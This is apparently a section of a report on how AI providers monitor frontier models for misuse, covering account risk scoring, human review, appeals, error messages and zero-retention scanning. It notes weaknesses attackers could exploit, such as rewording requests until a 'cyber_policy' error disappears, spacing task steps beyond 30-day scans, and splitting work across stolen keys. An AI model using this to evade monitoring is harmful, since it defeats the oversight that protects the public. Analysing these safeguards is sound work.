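OpenAI added a milder response for GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that the model would refuse a broader range of potentially risky cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. The company's monitors also read more context for these users. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained the model to refuse more requests from these accounts that could serve either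 defence or attack.

For example, Astra might tell most users how a known software flaw works but refuse to tell users with higher-risk accounts. They can still use the model for everything else, so a mistaken restriction does less damage than a mistaken suspension would, and OpenAI can act on weaker evidence.

But a wrong assessment could reinforce itself. A higher-risk user receives more refusals, and if OpenAI counted those refusals as evidence of risk, her risk score would keep rising. Pramod and colleagues found that monitors often treated an agent's refusal as confirmation of bad intent. In its announcement, OpenAI does not explain how it assesses accounts, whether it tells the customer, or how an account returns to normal treatment.

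In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. These figures measure each model's general resistance, but not how many attacks the stricter boundary stops or how many legitimate requests it blocks, which no outsider has measured.

Astra also has a monitor for agents that may be acting without authorisation. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may be asked to review the action before the agent continues. In the API, the task stops. Asking the user makes sense when an agent has misunderstood its instructions, because the user knows what she wanted, but it offers no protection against a malicious user, who would approve the action.

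### Human review at Microsoft and Anthropic

People can read only a small share of flagged requests. In the invented service with a million requests, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate raised about 10,090 alarms. A reviewer spending five minutes on each would need about 840 hours. A cascade that flags 0.05% of harmless requests and catches 85.5% of attacks would leave about 585 alarms, or 49 hours of reading.

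Microsoft uses automated review by default in Azure. Under its November 2025 rules, a language model may check a sample of the material that content classifiers and abuse-pattern scores have flagged, without storing it. Repeated jailbreak attempts raise the abuse-pattern score because they suggest intent.

If the automated review is unavailable or not confident enough, an authorised employee may read the text. The employee needs a manager's approval and a secure workstation, and must be located in the European Economic Area if the service is there. Reviewers can confirm or overrule the classifiers' decisions. Once Microsoft has confirmed abuse, it emails the customer, who usually has a chance to explain or fix the problem. Severe or repeated abuse can lead to suspension.

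Customers with confidential data can apply for monitoring without human review. Microsoft warns that this may make detection less accurate, but doesn't say by how much. It also tells these customers to be ready to answer notices of possible abuse if they want to avoid interruptions.

Anthropic publishes fewer details about its procedures. Besides steering or stopping answers, the company investigates patterns of violations and may warn an account holder or, in severe cases, close the account. It gives no threshold for either step and no usual deadline for responding to a warning. None of the three companies reports how often its reviewers overturn a flag, so outsiders can't tell how many mistakes human review corrects.

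### Security researchers and appeals

A security researcher who recreates a known flaw to test a fix may send the same request as an attacker. OpenAI admits its checks may stop legitimate security work, long-running agent tasks, and work that does not appear related to cybersecurity.

OpenAI's main remedy is to approve some researchers in advance through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. One of the programme's access levels, Daybreak Blue, is intended for defensive work. Approval covers only a particular person or service, project, model and product, so a researcher approved for one project may still be blocked in another. When OpenAI announced Astra's safeguards, it planned to limit the model's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first and expand access through Daybreak Blue later.

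For other users, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* recommends narrowing a blocked request, stating its defensive purpose and leaving out unnecessary details about how to exploit a flaw, but the researcher may need those details. An attacker can also claim a defensive purpose, although OpenAI says that rewording a forbidden request does not make it acceptable.

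Someone whose harmless requests keep failing can contact support with the error message, the time and the request ID. OpenAI's notices of account warnings, suspensions and closures include a link for an appeal. If a stolen key may have caused the problem, the owner should include the dates of the suspected access and the steps taken to secure the account. OpenAI treats restrictions for suspected theft separately from safety suspensions, which matters because the owner of a stolen key is a victim. OpenAI does not promise to restore an account after review, and it does not publish the share of appeals that succeed.

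### What an error message reveals

An honest developer needs to know why a request failed, but the same information helps someone who is testing the detector. When OpenAI's cybersecurity check stops a request, the API can return the error code "cyber_policy". The sender then knows which check to avoid and can change the text until the error disappears. Even an unexplained refusal gives some feedback, as Deep and colleagues showed with an attacker that saw only the model's replies.

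For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI may return the error in the middle of a streamed answer. The sender may already have part of the answer and can see roughly where the check stopped it. Holding back the whole stream reveals less, but the delay can still show that a check is running.

OpenAI's alerts about possibly unauthorised agent actions give developers little detail. According to OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert*, each alert has one of four types: data transfer, data access, destructive activity or other. The reason given only restates the type, and customers with zero data retention receive no reason at all. The alert also shows whether OpenAI recorded a block, but a recorded block does not confirm that the response stopped. Developers have to check their own logs to find out what the agent did.

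Steering gives an attacker less information, because the API returns no error. But an honest user who receives a vague answer doesn't know that a detector caused it, so she won't know to appeal.

### Checks under zero data retention

Many tracking methods need stored requests. The account baseline in the travel example used eight weeks of activity, and the MMD detector compared 1,500 requests at a time. But a hospital or law firm may be unable to let another company keep its prompts. Some of these customers use zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep prompts and answers after processing them. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and customers need its approval for zero data retention.

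A provider that stores no text can still check any earlier turns that the application resends with a request, but it cannot compare the request with the user's other conversations or those from other accounts.

For zero-retention customers, OpenAI checks each request and may return an error if it looks suspicious. It can also suspend a user or organisation once suspicious activity passes a threshold, so it must keep some record of earlier flags. This record would help against someone who keeps sending openly suspicious requests. It would miss the fake hotel notice if the fraudster asked each of the six questions in a separate conversation, because none of them scored high enough to be flagged. The provider could store embeddings or summaries to connect the questions, but these would contain information from the customer's text.

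Zero data retention also has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images for manual review if its classifier flags them as possible child sexual abuse material. It can withdraw zero retention for a particular customer and model after written notice. It may also keep content that its classifiers flag, and let employees read it, if it considers this necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk.

In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a 30-day data retention requirement for its Mythos-class models, which include Claude Fable 5. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the requirement applies even to organisations that otherwise have zero data retention. One reason is a type of jailbreak in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. This repetition is much easier to see when the requests are viewed together.

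Only a small group of Anthropic reviewers can read these conversations, for example after an automated flag, and each access goes into a log they cannot alter. Many companies still objected. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic had argued for keeping data for a "meaningful" period but had not shown that detection needed 30 days. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts the policy with OpenAI's plan to avoid retaining business customers' data.

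### Keeping the history in the customer's cloud

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise that the company announced in September 2026. The customer stores the prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, and Anthropic's software searches them for patterns. The service launched as a public beta in late November, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). It works on Anthropic's platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, but not yet on Microsoft Foundry.

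Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers still have to keep the data for 30 days. The cloud service occasionally runs 15-minute scans with Anthropic's software, which looks for signs of attempted cyberattacks, biological weapons development and stolen credentials. When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", a report that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security staff can use the report to find the conversations in their own storage and decide what to do. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot read the conversations.

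In August, OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, which it can use to decide whether to act against the customer. Its documentation now lists the system as an option for customers who set up their own storage. The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Where the prompts and answers stay | Who can read a flagged conversation |
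|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | With OpenAI, usually for up to 30 days | OpenAI staff |
| OpenAI, zero retention | Nowhere at OpenAI after processing | Nobody at OpenAI |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | In the customer's storage | The customer's staff |
| Anthropic, Mythos-class models | With Anthropic or the cloud provider, for 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
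| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud, for 30 days | The customer's staff |

Because these scans run after the model has answered, both companies still need checks on each request. An attacker who leaves more than 30 days between the steps of a task could also escape a scan that covers only the stored data. In September, Anthropic did not say how much of the stored history the software examines at once. Neither company said in its announcement whether the software can connect requests from different customers, which it would need to do to detect an attacker who split a task among keys stolen from several companies.

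Sending the alert to the customer works well against a thief or a dishonest employee, because the customer is the victim and knows what its staff should be doing. If the customer is the attacker, the alert warns the attacker. Anthropic would have its own alert but no conversation to examine, and it did not say in its announcement what action it would take.

Anthropic claims that its system is "state-of-the-art at preventing adversarial use", but it gives no detection or false-positive rates, and no outsider has measured them. Customers now do part of the work of handling false alarms, because their own staff must review them. Customers of OpenAI's system can investigate an alert in their own records and may choose to share the relevant text if they appeal. A law firm that chose zero retention to protect client documents may therefore have to show those documents to OpenAI to contest a mistaken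 suspension.
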